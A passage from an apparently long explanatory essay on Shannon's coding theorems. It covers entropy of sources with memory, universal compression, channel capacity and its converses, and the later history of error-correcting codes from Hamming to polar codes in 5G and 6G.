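At four tosses the code is within about 5 per cent of 0.469, much closer than the bound guarantees. Coding much longer blocks this way is impractical because the number of codewords doubles with each added toss. Arithmetic coding, a later development of Shannon's construction, calculates the codeword for one long sequence without listing the others.

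For sources in which one symbol is very rare, Shannon suggested a simpler code. The sender marks each rare symbol with a special string such as 0000, then writes in binary how many common symbols follow it, skipping any number whose binary form contains the string. With a suitable string length, this code approaches the ideal as the rare symbol's probability tends to zero.

### Sources with memory

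So far every symbol has been independent of the ones before it, but in English each letter depends on earlier letters. Shannon modelled this dependence with a source that moves among a finite number of states, where the current state fixes the probabilities of the next symbol. Each state i has its own entropy Hᵢ, and the entropy of the source is the average of these, weighted by how often the source is in each state.

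In one of his examples there are three letters, and each depends only on the letter before it:

| Previous letter | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C | Share of text | Entropy of next letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 9/27 | 0.722 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 16/27 | 1 |
| C | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/10 | 2/27 | 1.361 |

The average of the last column, weighted by share of text, gives an entropy of 0.934 bits per letter. A coder who knew the letter frequencies but ignored the order of the letters would calculate 1.254 bits and use about a third more digits than necessary.

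The proof by counting carries over almost unchanged. In a long sequence from an ergodic source, the number of times B follows A, for example, is very likely to be close to its expected value. The probability of a sequence depends on how often each such transition occurs, so almost every long sequence again has a probability near 2^(−NH), and Theorems 3 and 4 still hold.

One can also find H without knowing the states. Let G_N be the entropy of a block of N symbols divided by N, and let F_N be the entropy of the next symbol given the N − 1 before it. Shannon proved that F_N ≤ G_N, and that both tend to H without ever rising as N grows. In the three-letter example, F₂ already equals H, 0.934, because only one earlier letter matters, while G₂ is still 1.094. The best code for blocks of N symbols has a rate between G_N and G_N + 1/N, so its rate also tends to H.

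Shannon estimated that structure extending over about eight letters cuts the entropy of ordinary English to roughly half of what it would be if all letters were equally likely and independent. Several methods gave similar figures, including deleting letters from a passage and asking someone to restore them. If the person succeeds with half the letters missing, at least half the text was redundant. An ideal code that takes only this structure into account would therefore shorten English text by about half while using the same alphabet.

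### The cost of wrong probabilities

All these codes depend on probabilities, and a coder may have the wrong ones. Codeword lengths of log₂(1/q) are ideal for a source with probabilities q. If the true probabilities are p, the average length is

Σ p(x) log₂(1/q(x)) = H(p) + D(p‖q).

The penalty is exactly the relative entropy, the middle term in the formula for L above. (Shannon used this term differently, for the ratio of a source's entropy to the largest value it could have with the same symbols.) If the ideal lengths are not whole numbers, rounding adds less than one digit per codeword, and coding in blocks of N symbols reduces this to less than 1/N of a digit per symbol, as before. Under the logarithmic penalty, wrong probabilities raise a forecaster's average loss by the same amount.

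Small errors in the assumed probabilities add little to the code length. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.1 but the coder assumes 0.2, the code needs 0.522 bits per toss, only 0.053 more than the minimum. Treating the coin as fair adds 0.531 bits per toss. Using a code designed for the 0.1 coin on a fair one adds 0.737 bits, so each toss takes 1.737 bits and the compressed record is longer than the original. If the assumed distribution q gives zero probability to an outcome that can occur, the penalty is infinite, because the code has no codeword for that outcome.

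A designer sometimes chooses an inaccurate model on purpose. Shannon's example is a machine that calculates the digits of π. The digits are completely determined, so their entropy is zero, and the receiver could build the same machine instead of being sent the digits. If building a second machine is impractical, the designer can treat the digits as random and equally likely and use log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits for each.

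### Codes that do not need the probabilities

A code can also adapt to a source that its designer knows nothing about. For a coin of unknown bias, the sender can count the heads in 1,000 tosses and transmit the count, which takes 10 bits because there are 1,001 possible values. The sender then transmits the sequence's place in a list of all sequences with that many heads. With 100 heads there are about 2^464.4 such sequences, so the place takes 465 bits and the whole message takes 475. Someone who knew that heads had a probability of 0.1 could not get the average below 469 bits. The length of the count grows only with the logarithm of the number of tosses, so the bits it adds per toss tend to zero and the rate tends to the limit H, whatever the bias.

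This method works because the designer knew that the tosses were independent. Ziv and Lempel's *A Universal Algorithm for Sequential Data Compression* (1977) describes a code that does not need that assumption. It replaces repeated strings with references to their earlier occurrence. To encode ABABABABC, the sender transmits A and B, then an instruction to go back two places, copy six letters and add a C. The receiver can copy six letters from two places back because it can reuse letters it has just written. Ziv and Lempel proved, without assigning probabilities to the source, that the code's compression approaches the best that certain standard types of code can achieve when their designers know the source completely.

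Typical sequences explain why compression by references to earlier occurrences approaches the entropy. In an ergodic source that is also stationary, meaning that its statistics do not change over time, a string with probability p recurs on average once every 1/p positions. A typical string of n symbols has a probability near 2^(−nH), so its last occurrence is usually about 2^(nH) positions back, and writing that distance takes about nH bits. For example, a particular string of 20 tosses of the 0.1 coin with two heads has a probability of about 1/666. A reference to a position 666 places back takes about 9.4 bits, which matches nH = 20 × 0.469 ≈ 9.4.

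The sender must also transmit the length of each match and the symbol that follows it. This overhead matters less as the matches get longer, but long matches require a lot of earlier text. A million recorded tosses of the 0.1 coin typically contain matches of only about 42 tosses, and doubling the record lengthens them by about two tosses. The code approaches the limit for every such source, but slowly.

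## The noisy-channel theorem: capacity as the limit of reliable transmission

The source-coding theorem assumes that every digit arrives as sent. To study noise, Shannon used the line described earlier, which carries 1,000 binary digits a second, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and gets one in a hundred wrong. Subtracting the ten expected errors gives 990 bits of information a second, but Shannon's figure is 919.

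The figure of 990 is too high because the receiver does not know which ten of the 1,000 digits are wrong, so every digit is in some doubt. If the receiver knew, it could flip those ten back and recover all 1,000.

### The cost of repairing the errors

The equivocation, which is the conditional entropy of the input given the output, measures this doubt. On the one-percent channel, as we can call Shannon's line, each received digit is right with probability 0.99 and wrong with probability 0.01, so

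H(X|Y) = 0.01 × log₂ 100 + 0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) = 0.0664 + 0.0144 = 0.081 bits per digit.

That is 81 bits a second, the capacity that the observer in Shannon's Theorem 10 needs on a second line to correct nearly all the errors.

The source-coding theorem explains why 81 bits a second are enough. Suppose the observer writes a 1 for every wrong digit and a 0 for every right one. Each entry is independently 1 with probability 0.01, so the record has an entropy of 0.081 bits per digit and can be compressed to just over 81 bits a second. Counting gives a similar figure. Ten errors can be placed among 1,000 digits in about 2.6 × 10²³ ways, which take 78 bits to tell apart. Reporting the number of errors, which varies from second to second, takes a few more bits.

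To see why less is not enough, let Z be the signal on the second line. Learning Z cannot reduce anyone's uncertainty by more than the entropy of Z, so

H(X|Y, Z) ≥ H(X|Y) − H(Z).

If the observer can send only 60 bits a second, at least 21 bits a second of uncertainty remain, so some errors go uncorrected.

Theorem 10 gives the equivocation an operational meaning, but real lines rarely have an observer, so the sender has to include the extra information in the transmission itself, before knowing which digits the noise will flip. Giving up 81 digits in every 1,000 is not obviously enough.

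### The capacity of the one-percent channel

The figure of 0.919 bits per digit assumes that the sender uses 0 and 1 equally often. To check whether another mixture would do better, it helps to write the mutual information the other way round:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

This is the entropy of what arrives, minus the part that comes from the noise. The noise flips one digit in a hundred whatever the sender does, so H(Y|X) is always 0.081. H(Y) is at most one bit, and reaches one bit when 0 and 1 are equally likely. Hence

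C = 1 − 0.081 = 0.919 bits per use.

A sender who used 1 only a tenth of the time would get 0.413.

Some channels reach capacity only if the sender uses some symbols more often than others. In another of Shannon's examples, the channel has three symbols. The noise never affects A, but it can turn B into C or C into B. If the probability of each error is 0.1, the sender should use A about 41 per cent of the time and divide the rest equally between B and C. The capacity is then 1.290 bits, slightly more than the 1.272 bits that equal use would give. If the noise swaps B and C half the time, the receiver cannot tell them apart, so they act as a single symbol and the capacity falls to one bit.

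### Why a positive capacity was surprising

The obvious way to protect a message is to repeat it. MacKay (2003), in *Introduction to Information Theory*, calculates how well this works when the channel flips each digit with probability f. If each digit is sent three times, the majority vote is wrong when the noise flips two or three of the copies, which has probability 3f² − 2f³. For f = 0.01, this is about 0.0003. Sending more copies reduces the error probability further but lowers the rate.

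| Code | Rate | Chance of error per message bit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No repetition | 1 | 0.01 |
| Three copies | 1/3 | 0.0003 |
| Five copies | 1/5 | 0.00001 |
| Seven copies | 1/7 | 0.0000003 |

MacKay estimates that a disk drive needs an error probability of about 10⁻¹⁵ per bit, which would take nineteen copies of each bit on this channel. No fixed number of copies is enough for messages of every length. A million-bit message arrives with about 300 errors if each bit is sent three times, and with seven copies there is still a 29 per cent chance of at least one error. The number of copies needed to keep the whole message correct grows with its length, so the rate falls towards zero.

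MacKay describes a widespread belief before 1948 that a code could achieve a vanishing error probability only at a vanishing rate. Shannon agreed that one would expect this. If it were true, he wrote, there would be "only a capacity for a given frequency of errors", and that capacity would fall as the permitted frequency fell. The formula for C would then not describe a limit on reliable transmission.

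Other codes do better than repetition. Shannon's paper includes one, found by a method of Richard Hamming's, that sends four message digits in every block of seven. The message digits go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and the sender chooses the other three to satisfy these rules:

- Digits 4, 5, 6 and 7 contain an even number of 1s.
- Digits 2, 3, 6 and 7 contain an even number of 1s.
- Digits 1, 3, 5 and 7 contain an even number of 1s.

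The receiver checks the rules in this order, writing 0 for an even count and 1 for an odd one. The resulting binary number is the position of the wrong digit. For example, the message 1011 is sent as 0110011. If noise flips the sixth digit, the checks give 110, which is 6 in binary.

Shannon invented a channel that suits this code. Its noise either leaves a block of seven digits alone or flips exactly one of them, and all eight possibilities are equally likely. The noise has an entropy of three bits per block, so the capacity is (7 − 3)/7 = 4/7, or about 0.571. The code has that rate and makes no errors. On the one-percent channel, however, the code fails when the noise flips two digits in the same block, and about 0.0009 of the message bits come out wrong. This is much better than repetition, but it doesn't suggest that the error could vanish at a rate anywhere near 0.919.

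### Codes chosen at random

Shannon proved in Theorem 11 that codes exist at every rate below the capacity C with an error probability as small as one likes. He did this by averaging the error over all possible codes, without constructing any of the good ones.

Suppose we want a rate of 0.9 on the one-percent channel, using codewords of 1,000 digits. There are 2^900 messages, and each needs a codeword. We choose each codeword by tossing a fair coin 1,000 times, and give the complete list to both the sender and the receiver.

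When a 1,000-digit string arrives, noise has probably flipped about ten of its digits. The errors have an entropy of 0.081 bits per digit, so there are about 2^81 likely noise patterns, and about 2^81 input strings that could plausibly have produced the output. The receiver looks for codewords among those strings and, if it finds exactly one, decides that the sender transmitted it.

This can fail in two ways. The noise may be so unusual that the true codeword is not among the plausible causes, but the law of large numbers makes that rare for long strings. Alternatively, some other codeword may be among them. Each of the other codewords is equally likely to be any of the 2^1000 strings, so it is a plausible cause with probability 2^81/2^1000, or 2^(−919). There are about 2^900 other codewords, so the expected number of false candidates is

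2^900 × 2^(−919) = 2^(−19),

or about one in 500,000.

For n channel uses and a rate of R, the same calculation gives

2^(nR) × 2^(nH(X|Y)) / 2^(nH(X)) = 2^(−n(I(X;Y) − R)).

If the best input probabilities are unequal, drawing the codewords with those probabilities makes the mutual information equal to C. As n grows, the expected number of false candidates shrinks towards zero if R is less than C and grows without limit if R is greater than C.

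Mutual information therefore determines how often an unrelated codeword looks like the right one. Lecture notes from CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science, derive the same probability by counting typical sequences. There are about 2^(nH(X)) typical inputs and 2^(nH(Y)) typical outputs, but only about 2^(nH(X,Y)) pairs that typically occur together. A typical input and a typical output chosen independently form such a pair with probability about 2^(nH(X,Y) − nH(X) − nH(Y)), which equals 2^(−nI(X;Y)).

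The figure of one in 500,000 is too low for 1,000 digits, because it leaves out noise that flips more digits than average. Suppose the receiver picks the codeword that differs from the received string in the fewest places. At a rate of 0.9, random codes then fail on average about one time in seven for blocks of 1,000 digits, about one time in 600 for blocks of 10,000, and less than once in a billion billion times for blocks of 100,000.

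These are averages over all codes. The codes cannot all be worse than average, so at least one must do as well as the average, which proves the theorem. Almost all the codes are good, because no more than one in a thousand can have an error probability over a thousand times the average. So with blocks of 100,000 digits, nearly any list made by tossing coins would work.

A code's error probability is an average over its messages, so a few messages might have a much higher error probability than the rest. Discarding the worse half of the codewords leaves only messages whose error probability is at most twice the original average. This removes one bit per block, which hardly affects the rate of a long code.

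MacKay illustrates the theorem with disk drives that flip one bit in ten. With repetition, it takes about sixty of these drives to make one with an error probability of 10⁻¹⁵. Two are enough with a good code, because a rate of 1/2 is below the channel's capacity of 0.53. He adds that the drives might have to be very large to hold long enough blocks.

### A proof without random codes

In *The Coding of Messages Subject to Chance Errors* (1957), the statistician Jacob Wolfowitz called it "questionable whether random codes are properly codes at all". He preferred to choose codewords one at a time, using an idea Amiel Feinstein had published three years earlier.

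Suppose we send 1,000 digits over the one-percent channel. We start with any typical input string and reserve for it the roughly 2^81 outputs it is likely to produce. Then we find another input whose likely outputs are mostly unreserved, and reserve for it the ones that are still free. We continue until no such input remains.

By then, every typical input has a substantial chance of producing an output that already belongs to some codeword. The reserved outputs therefore have a substantial total probability, and any set of outputs with this property must contain about 2^1000 strings, give or take a factor that does not affect the rate for long blocks. No codeword has reserved more than about 2^81 of them. There must be at least about

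2^1000 / 2^81 = 2^919

codewords, which is a rate of 0.919. For other channels, the number is 2^(nH(Y)) divided by 2^(nH(Y|X)), and the exponent is again n times the mutual information. Every message in this code meets the chosen error standard, so there is no need to discard any codewords.

### Fano's inequality and the converse

Shannon argued for the converse as follows. If a source produces information faster than C, the equivocation must be at least as large as the excess. Otherwise the input's entropy minus the equivocation would exceed C, which is by definition the maximum of that difference. For example, if a sender puts 1,000 fresh bits a second into the one-percent channel, the receiver is left with an equivocation of at least 81 bits a second.

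This is a limit on equivocation, not yet on errors. One still has to show that a receiver with so much remaining uncertainty must often choose the wrong message. An inequality that Robert Fano derived in the 1950s fills the gap. Weissman, Alkan and colleagues (2015), in *EE376A Information Theory Lecture 12*, state it for a guess about any random quantity. If the receiver has to choose among M messages and is wrong with probability P, then

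H(message | output) ≤ h(P) + P log₂(M − 1),

where h(P) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability P.

To see why, suppose the observer from Theorem 10 now corrects the receiver's final choice of message instead of the separate digits. Reporting whether the choice is right takes at most h(P) bits on average. If it is wrong, the observer must also identify the correct message among the M − 1 others, which takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits. These reports would remove all the receiver's uncertainty, so the uncertainty cannot have been greater than their average length. For instance, if a player names the wrong card from a pack of 32 a tenth of the time, the remaining uncertainty is at most 0.469 + 0.1 × log₂ 31, or 0.964 bits.

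Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show how the converse follows. With 2^(nR) equally likely messages, the entropy of the message is nR bits. This is the sum of the information that the output gives about the message and the uncertainty that remains:

nR = I(message; output) + H(message | output).

The mutual information is at most nC. The entropy of n output digits cannot exceed the sum of their separate entropies, and the noise affects each digit independently, so n uses of the channel cannot give more than n times the most that one use can give. By Fano's inequality, the remaining uncertainty is at most 1 + PnR. Therefore

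nR ≤ nC + 1 + PnR,

and rearranging gives

P ≥ 1 − C/R − 1/(nR).

For any rate R above C, the right side approaches 1 − C/R, which is positive, as n grows. At a rate of 0.95 on the one-percent channel, long codes must have an error probability of at least about 3.2 per cent, whatever method the sender and receiver use.

### The strong converse

The bound of 3.2 per cent is far below the true error probability. For uncoded messages, which have a rate of 1, the formula gives a minimum error probability of about 8 per cent, but a block of 1,000 uncoded digits gets through the one-per-cent channel intact only about once in 23,000 attempts. The strong converse establishes that, at any fixed rate above capacity, the error probability of even the best codes tends to 1 as the block length increases.

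For the one-percent channel, this follows from the converse of the source-coding theorem. There are 2^n possible received strings, and the receiver can interpret each as only one message. With 2^(nR) messages, each message has 2^(n(1−R)) strings on average, so a code can correct at most that many noise patterns per codeword on average. The noise pattern is a source with an entropy of 0.081 bits per digit. If 1 − R is less than 0.081, the patterns that the code can correct have a total probability close to zero when n is large. At a rate of 0.95, any code's probability of success is at most about 12 per cent with 1,000 digits and about one in a million with 10,000.

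Wolfowitz proved the strong converse for memoryless binary channels in general. He sorted the codewords into groups by their proportion of 1s, with the number of groups growing only as the square root of n. The codewords in one group can together produce about 2^(nH(Y)) likely outputs, and the decoder must assign about 2^(nH(Y|X)) of them to each codeword, so the group cannot have many more than 2^(nC) members. Adding up the groups gives a limit of 2^(nC + K√n) codewords, where the constant K depends on the channel and the accepted error probability. The K√n term adds only K/√n to the rate, which goes to zero as n grows.

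Shannon had stated this result in 1948 as Theorem 12. If N(q) is the largest number of messages that a code can distinguish in n uses with an error probability of at most q, then

(log₂ N(q))/n → C as n grows, for every q strictly between 0 and 1.

Accepting failure half the time, or even 99 per cent of the time, does not raise the limit on a channel's rate, so a channel has the same capacity for every standard of reliability. This result is the counterpart of Theorem 4, by which the rate needed to compress a source does not depend on the share of the probability one wants to cover.

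Shannon did not prove Theorem 12. Affeldt, Hagiwara and Sénizergues write in *Formalization of Shannon's Theorems* that he did not prove the converse even informally. That is fair for the strong converse, but he did give the argument from equivocation for the weak converse, though it needs Fano's inequality to bound the error probability. Other mathematicians later made his proofs rigorous, and Affeldt and colleagues checked both coding theorems by computer, including the strong converse.

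In all these results, a message counts as wrong if any part of it is wrong. If the receiver can put up with a fraction b of wrong bits, higher rates are possible. MacKay gives the limit for a binary channel as

R = C/(1 − h(b)).

Accepting one wrong bit in a thousand raises the limit on the one-percent channel only from 0.919 to 0.930. Accepting one in a hundred raises it to 1, which the sender can reach by transmitting the message uncoded. The 990 correct digits a second in Shannon's puzzle are therefore the best possible result for someone who accepts errors in 1 percent of the message, but they are not 990 bits of reliable information.

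### From the source to the receiver

Shannon stated Theorem 11 for a source with an entropy of H bits a second, so it covers compression and transmission together. A code can deliver the source's output almost without error if H is less than C, but not if H is greater than C. Shannon's four-letter source has an entropy of 7/4 bits per letter. The one-percent channel carries 1,000 digits a second and has a capacity of 919 bits a second, so the limit is 919/1.75, or about 525 letters a second. Sending each letter as a fixed two-digit label would use all 1,000 digits to send 500 letters a second, leaving none to protect against noise.

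To approach the limit, the sender can remove the source's redundancy and then add redundancy designed for the noise. Shannon noted that leaving the original redundancy in place also helps, if the receiver uses it. For example, telegraph companies did not compress English, so a reader could still reconstruct a telegram from context when many letters were wrong. Shannon thought uncompressed English was probably not a bad approximation to an ideal code in many cases, since sensible English sentences are scattered fairly irregularly among all possible strings of letters.

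### What the proof does not provide

The proof of Theorem 11 does not provide a usable code. A random code with blocks of 1,000 digits and a rate of 0.9 has 2^900 codewords, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe and too many to store or search. Shannon wrote that, apart from trivial cases and certain limiting situations, no one had found an explicit series of codes that approached the ideal. This was odd, given that almost all codes are good, and he suspected it was related to the difficulty of giving an explicit rule for a sequence that looks random. Practical codes with rates close to capacity came decades later.

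The theorem also does not guarantee a short delay. The receiver has to wait for the whole block because noise is predictable enough to correct only over a large sample. At 1,000 digits a second, a block of 100,000 digits takes 100 seconds to arrive. Capacity is the limit on the rate of reliable transmission as blocks grow ever longer, and finding the best rate for a fixed block length is a separate problem.

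Finally, the theorem does not guarantee that a particular message will arrive correctly. The noise on the one-percent channel can turn any string into any other string of the same length, so every code with more than one message sometimes fails, although a good code makes failure rare. Capacity limits how many different messages a code can reliably distinguish. This limit is the same whichever message the sender chooses, so capacity does not measure how much that message tells its reader.

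## How the theorems gave engineers a common unit and a target

John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, knew Shannon while Shannon was developing his theory. In *The Early Days of Information Theory*, Pierce (1973) wrote that entropy and capacity are important "because they are related by a theorem". He meant Shannon's Theorem 11, which states that a code can deliver a source's output almost without error if the source's entropy per second is below the channel's capacity, and that no code can if it is above.

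### Compressing and protecting separately

Gündüz, Erkip and colleagues (2008) draw two practical consequences from this theorem in *Source and Channel Coding for Correlated Sources Over Multiuser Channels*. An engineer only needs to compare two numbers to find out whether reliable transmission is possible. Also, one person can design the compression while another designs the error protection, without reducing the rate they can reach together. Engineers call this source–channel separation.

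For the four-letter source and the one-percent channel, the limit is about 525 letters a second. At 500 letters a second, the source produces 875 bits a second. Shannon's code, which represents the four letters as 0, 10, 110 and 111, turns them into an average of 875 binary digits a second, and a channel code with a rate of 0.875 expands these to the 1,000 that the channel carries. Because that rate is below the capacity of 0.919, channel codes with long enough blocks can make errors as rare as desired.

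At 550 letters a second, the source produces 962.5 bits a second. The channel code would need a rate of 0.9625, which is above the channel's capacity. Combining the source and channel codes into a single, cleverer code would not help, because the converse applies to every code.

When source and channel coding are separate, the channel code can be designed without knowing anything about the source's letters, and the source code without knowing anything about the noise. With ten kinds of source and ten kinds of channel, engineers need twenty codes instead of a hundred. *On Source-Channel Separation in Networks* (2009) describes this as permission to compress every source into bits without worrying about the physical medium. Separation makes the bit a common unit. If the best way to compress a picture depended on whether it was sent by wire or radio, engineers could not tell from its size in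 bits which links could carry it.

The division of labour works only if the channel code corrects almost all errors, since one wrong digit in compressed data can affect many letters. The letters ABACABAD become 01001100100111. If noise flips the first digit, the receiver decodes CACABAD, which has one letter fewer, so every later letter is in the wrong place. The theorem also allows unlimited delay and computation, and assumes that the statistics of the source and the noise are stable.

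### Several senders on one channel

Separation can fail when several people share a channel. According to Gündüz and colleagues, Shannon found the first example, in which two people talk over a two-way channel. *Multiple Access Channels with Arbitrarily Correlated Sources* (Cover, El Gamal and Salehi, 1980) gives a simpler one. Two senders each have one binary digit to send, and neither can see the other's. The channel has no noise, but the receiver gets only the sum of the two digits. The first sender never has 0 when the second has 1, and the other three combinations are equally likely.

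| First sender | Second sender | Received sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

The pair has an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. David Slepian and Jack Wolf had shown that two senders can compress correlated data to its joint entropy without communicating. But the standard channel codes for two senders then use independent inputs, and the sum of two independent binary digits has an entropy of at most 1.5 bits. It reaches that maximum when each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which makes the sum 1 half the time and 0 and 2 a quarter of the time each. The separate design fails because 1.58 is more than 1.5.

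Sending the digits uncoded works every time, because each sum can come from only one pair of digits. The correlation between the senders makes the three sums equally likely, which is the best use of this channel, and compression removes that correlation. The separate design would have to use the channel about 6 per cent more often to be reliable.

Cover and colleagues also found an exact condition for reliable transmission from two correlated senders, but it involves blocks of every length. They titled that part of their paper "An Uncomputable Expression for the Capacity Region". Such a theorem has both an achievability half and a converse, but it doesn't give engineers a number to use for comparison.

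Tian, Chen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimality and Approximate Optimality of Source-Channel Separation in Networks*, identified large classes of networks in which separation is still optimal. In one class, the links do not interfere with each other, and the sources may be correlated in any way. In another, the links may interfere, but the sources are independent and each has a single destination. Nobody knows the limits of many of these networks, so Tian and colleagues showed how to convert any working scheme into one that codes the source and channel separately and works equally well.

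### The gap to capacity

For half a century after 1948, the central aim of channel coding was to find practical codes that approach capacity, according to Costello and Forney, in *Channel Coding*. The usual test was a radio channel whose noise adds a random amount, with a bell-shaped distribution, to each pulse. For such a channel with a bandwidth of W hertz, signal power P and noise power N, Shannon's formula is

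C = W log₂(1 + P/N) bits per second.

A code with a rate of 1/2 sends one message bit a second for each hertz. That requires log₂(1 + P/N) to be at least 1, so the signal must be at least as strong as the noise. The table compares this minimum with the energy per message bit that various codes need to keep errors to at most about one bit in 100,000. Decibels are a logarithmic scale on which 10 decibels is a factor of ten and 3 decibels is roughly a doubling.

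| Code | Rate | Energy, as a multiple of the minimum | Gap in decibels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| Hamming's seven-digit code | 4/7 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Golay's 23-digit code (1949) | 12/23 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Turbo code (1993) | 1/2 | 1.17 | 0.7 |
| Low-density parity-check code (2001) | 1/2 | 1.05 | 0.2 |

The first three figures assume a receiver that decides whether each pulse is a 0 or a 1 before it corrects any errors. (The minimum rises with the rate, to 1.5 on this scale for uncoded pulses, but by only a few per cent for the Hamming and Golay codes.)

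Pierce notes that errors in relay computers led Hamming to his code. Hamming was not trying to approach capacity. The algebraic codes that dominated the next two decades were usually guaranteed to correct every pattern of up to a certain number of errors. Golay's code, for example, corrects any three errors in 23 digits. Approaching capacity instead requires correcting nearly all the likely error patterns in a very long block, and allows failure on a few unlucky ones.

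Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima introduced turbo codes in 1993. The sender runs the message through two simple encoders, scrambling the order of the bits before the second. The receiver has a decoder for each encoder. The first decoder estimates how likely each bit is to be a 1 and passes its estimates to the second, which improves them using the check bits from the second encoder and passes them back. After repeated rounds, the estimates usually settle on the right message. The 1993 code worked on blocks of about 65,000 bits.

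Robert Gallager developed low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes in the early 1960s, and researchers returned to them in the 1990s. Like Hamming's code, they require certain groups of digits to contain an even number of 1s. There may be thousands of these rules, but each covers only a few digits, so a decoder can work by passing probabilities back and forth between digits and rules. The 2001 code in the table, by Sae-Young Chung and colleagues, had blocks of ten million digits and got one bit in a million wrong. It needed less than 1 per cent more energy than the theoretical minimum for pulses with only two levels.

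In 2009 Erdal Arıkan published polar codes and proved that they reach capacity on a broad class of binary channels. The idea is easiest to follow on a channel that erases each digit independently with probability 1/2 and shows the receiver which ones are missing. Its capacity is half a bit per use. To send two digits u and v, the sender transmits u + v (counting 1 + 1 as 0) and then v. The receiver can recover u only if both transmissions arrive, so it fails with probability 3/4. Given u, it can recover v from either transmission, so it fails with probability 1/4.

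The average is still 1/2, but one position has become worse and the other better. Applying the same step to pairs of equally good positions gives failure probabilities of 15/16, 9/16, 7/16 and 1/16, and a third round gives eight positions with probabilities ranging from 0.996 to 0.004. After many rounds, almost every position is either nearly perfect or nearly useless, and the fraction that are nearly perfect approaches the capacity, 1/2. The sender puts message bits in the good positions and fills the bad ones with zeros that the receiver already knows. Polar codes are the kind of explicit series that Shannon lacked in 1948, and they take little computation to encode and decode.

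### Mobile networks near the limit

Third- and fourth-generation mobile networks used turbo codes, and 5G uses LDPC codes for data and polar codes for control signals (*Industrial Viewpoints on RAN Technologies for 6G*, 2025).

Shafi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Has The Physical Layer Matured?*, compared 5G cells in the field with the capacity bound. The cells initially appeared to fall well short, but only about 58 per cent of the bandwidth and time carries data to users. About a quarter goes to traffic from users, roughly three-fourteenths of the remainder goes to control information, and a narrow guard band separates neighbouring channels. After allowing for these deductions, Shafi and colleagues found that the cells were operating close to capacity, though they measured only places with strong signals.

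Part of the remaining gap comes from the choice of input probabilities. Mobile systems normally use all their signal levels equally often, but the best inputs for this kind of channel have a bell-shaped distribution. The mismatch can raise the power needed by up to 1.53 decibels, or 42 per cent, and using strong signals less often can recover about 1 decibel in some systems.

The baseline design for 6G reuses the 5G codes, with a new LDPC design planned for the highest data rates. Researchers are still comparing improved LDPC and polar codes as candidates for a single scheme, as in *Towards a Unified Coding Scheme for 6G* (2026). *Towards Self-Organizing Channel Coding in 6G-Enabled IoT Networks* (2026) lists decoding complexity, energy use, delay and flexibility among the factors that now matter. Shafi and colleagues expect the largest gains to come from more antennas, which can create additional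 paths between transmitter and receiver and so raise the capacity itself.

Knowing the limit helps engineers decide where to look for improvements. Pierce compared the theory to the laws of thermodynamics because it separates the possible from the impossible. He wrote that inventors stopped proposing coding schemes "analogous to perpetual motion" and began to aim for efficient transmission over a noisy channel with almost no errors, which few had thought possible.

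### A unit like the gallon

Hartley's logarithmic measure of 1928 offers a rough comparison for judging whether the theorems persuaded engineers to adopt Shannon's measures. It was available for twenty years without a coding theorem, and Pierce judged that its success in clearing up difficult problems "was not great". But it also ignored noise and unequal probabilities, so the missing theorem was not its only weakness. A better comparison is the formula for C above, which Norbert Wiener derived independently and for which William Tuller published his own justification in 1949. Pierce thought the heart of Shannon's theory was the idea of encoding a source efficiently so that it can cross a limited channel with negligible error, rather than this formula.

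Some contemporaries said that the measures depended on the theorems. Feinstein (1954), in *A New Basic Theorem of Information Theory*, wrote that whether a definition of an intuitive concept is reasonable and useful depends "for the most part on theorems" whose assumptions use the newly defined terms but whose conclusions use only terms that people already had. The noisy-channel theorem fits this description because it starts from mutual information and ends with a number of messages and a frequency of errors. Feinstein added that one could define capacity by these two quantities alone, without mentioning information.

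Engineers outside this small circle often valued the unit first. *Engineering Theory and Mathematics in the Early Development of Information Theory* (Varshney, 2004) quotes Jerome Wiesner, who directed an electronics laboratory at MIT, as saying in 1953 that communication engineers had been like petroleum engineers without "a measuring unit like the gallon". Varshney found that some engineers used the theory to evaluate existing systems and others treated it as an ideal to work towards. Nelson Blachman, for instance, calculated how much capacity a radio system loses if it varies only the strength of its signal or only the phase. In the mid-1950s, engineers designed a fairly simple code for sending drawings by facsimile that needed only about 12 per cent of the usual rate.

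Others found the theorems of little use. The codes required equipment too complicated to build, and a study of telephone messages about ten digits long found that the choice of code made little difference. Edgar Gilbert of Bell Laboratories objected in 1952 that the noisy-channel theorem limits only the average error, so a telephone system could satisfy it and still keep getting certain numbers wrong. Feinstein's codes, published two years later, met this objection by applying the same limit on error probability to every message.

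Mathematicians took longer to accept the theorems. Joseph Doob, reviewing the 1948 paper, doubted whether Shannon's "mathematical intentions are honorable", and more rigorous proofs began to appear only in 1953. By then engineers had already held conferences on the subject. The theorems influenced engineers decades before anyone could build a code that came close to the limit.

### Prestige from other sources

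The theory also became famous for reasons that had little to do with coding. Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation wrote an explanation for general readers, which the University of Illinois Press published with Shannon's paper in 1949. *Building a Bandwagon*, a chapter of the Shannon biography *A Mind at Play*, reports that the book sold 6,000 copies in four years and more than 51,000 by 1990. Weaver suggested that the theory could contribute to the study of meaning and of how messages affect behaviour, two subjects Shannon had left out.

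The word "entropy" connected the theory to physics. In a popular story, the mathematician John von Neumann advised Shannon to use the name because nobody understood it, so Shannon would win every argument. Shannon later said he was quite sure this had not happened, and he had used the word in a confidential report on cryptography in 1945. Several physicists tried to relate his entropy to that of statistical mechanics. Pierce called this an "entirely legitimate diversion", though still a diversion because it did not involve choosing a code.

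He made a similar complaint about estimates that the human ear handles 50,000 bits a second and the eye 4.3 million. The encoding in the nervous system is already fixed, and nobody knew the details of the source or the destination. The figures also seemed unreasonably high to him.

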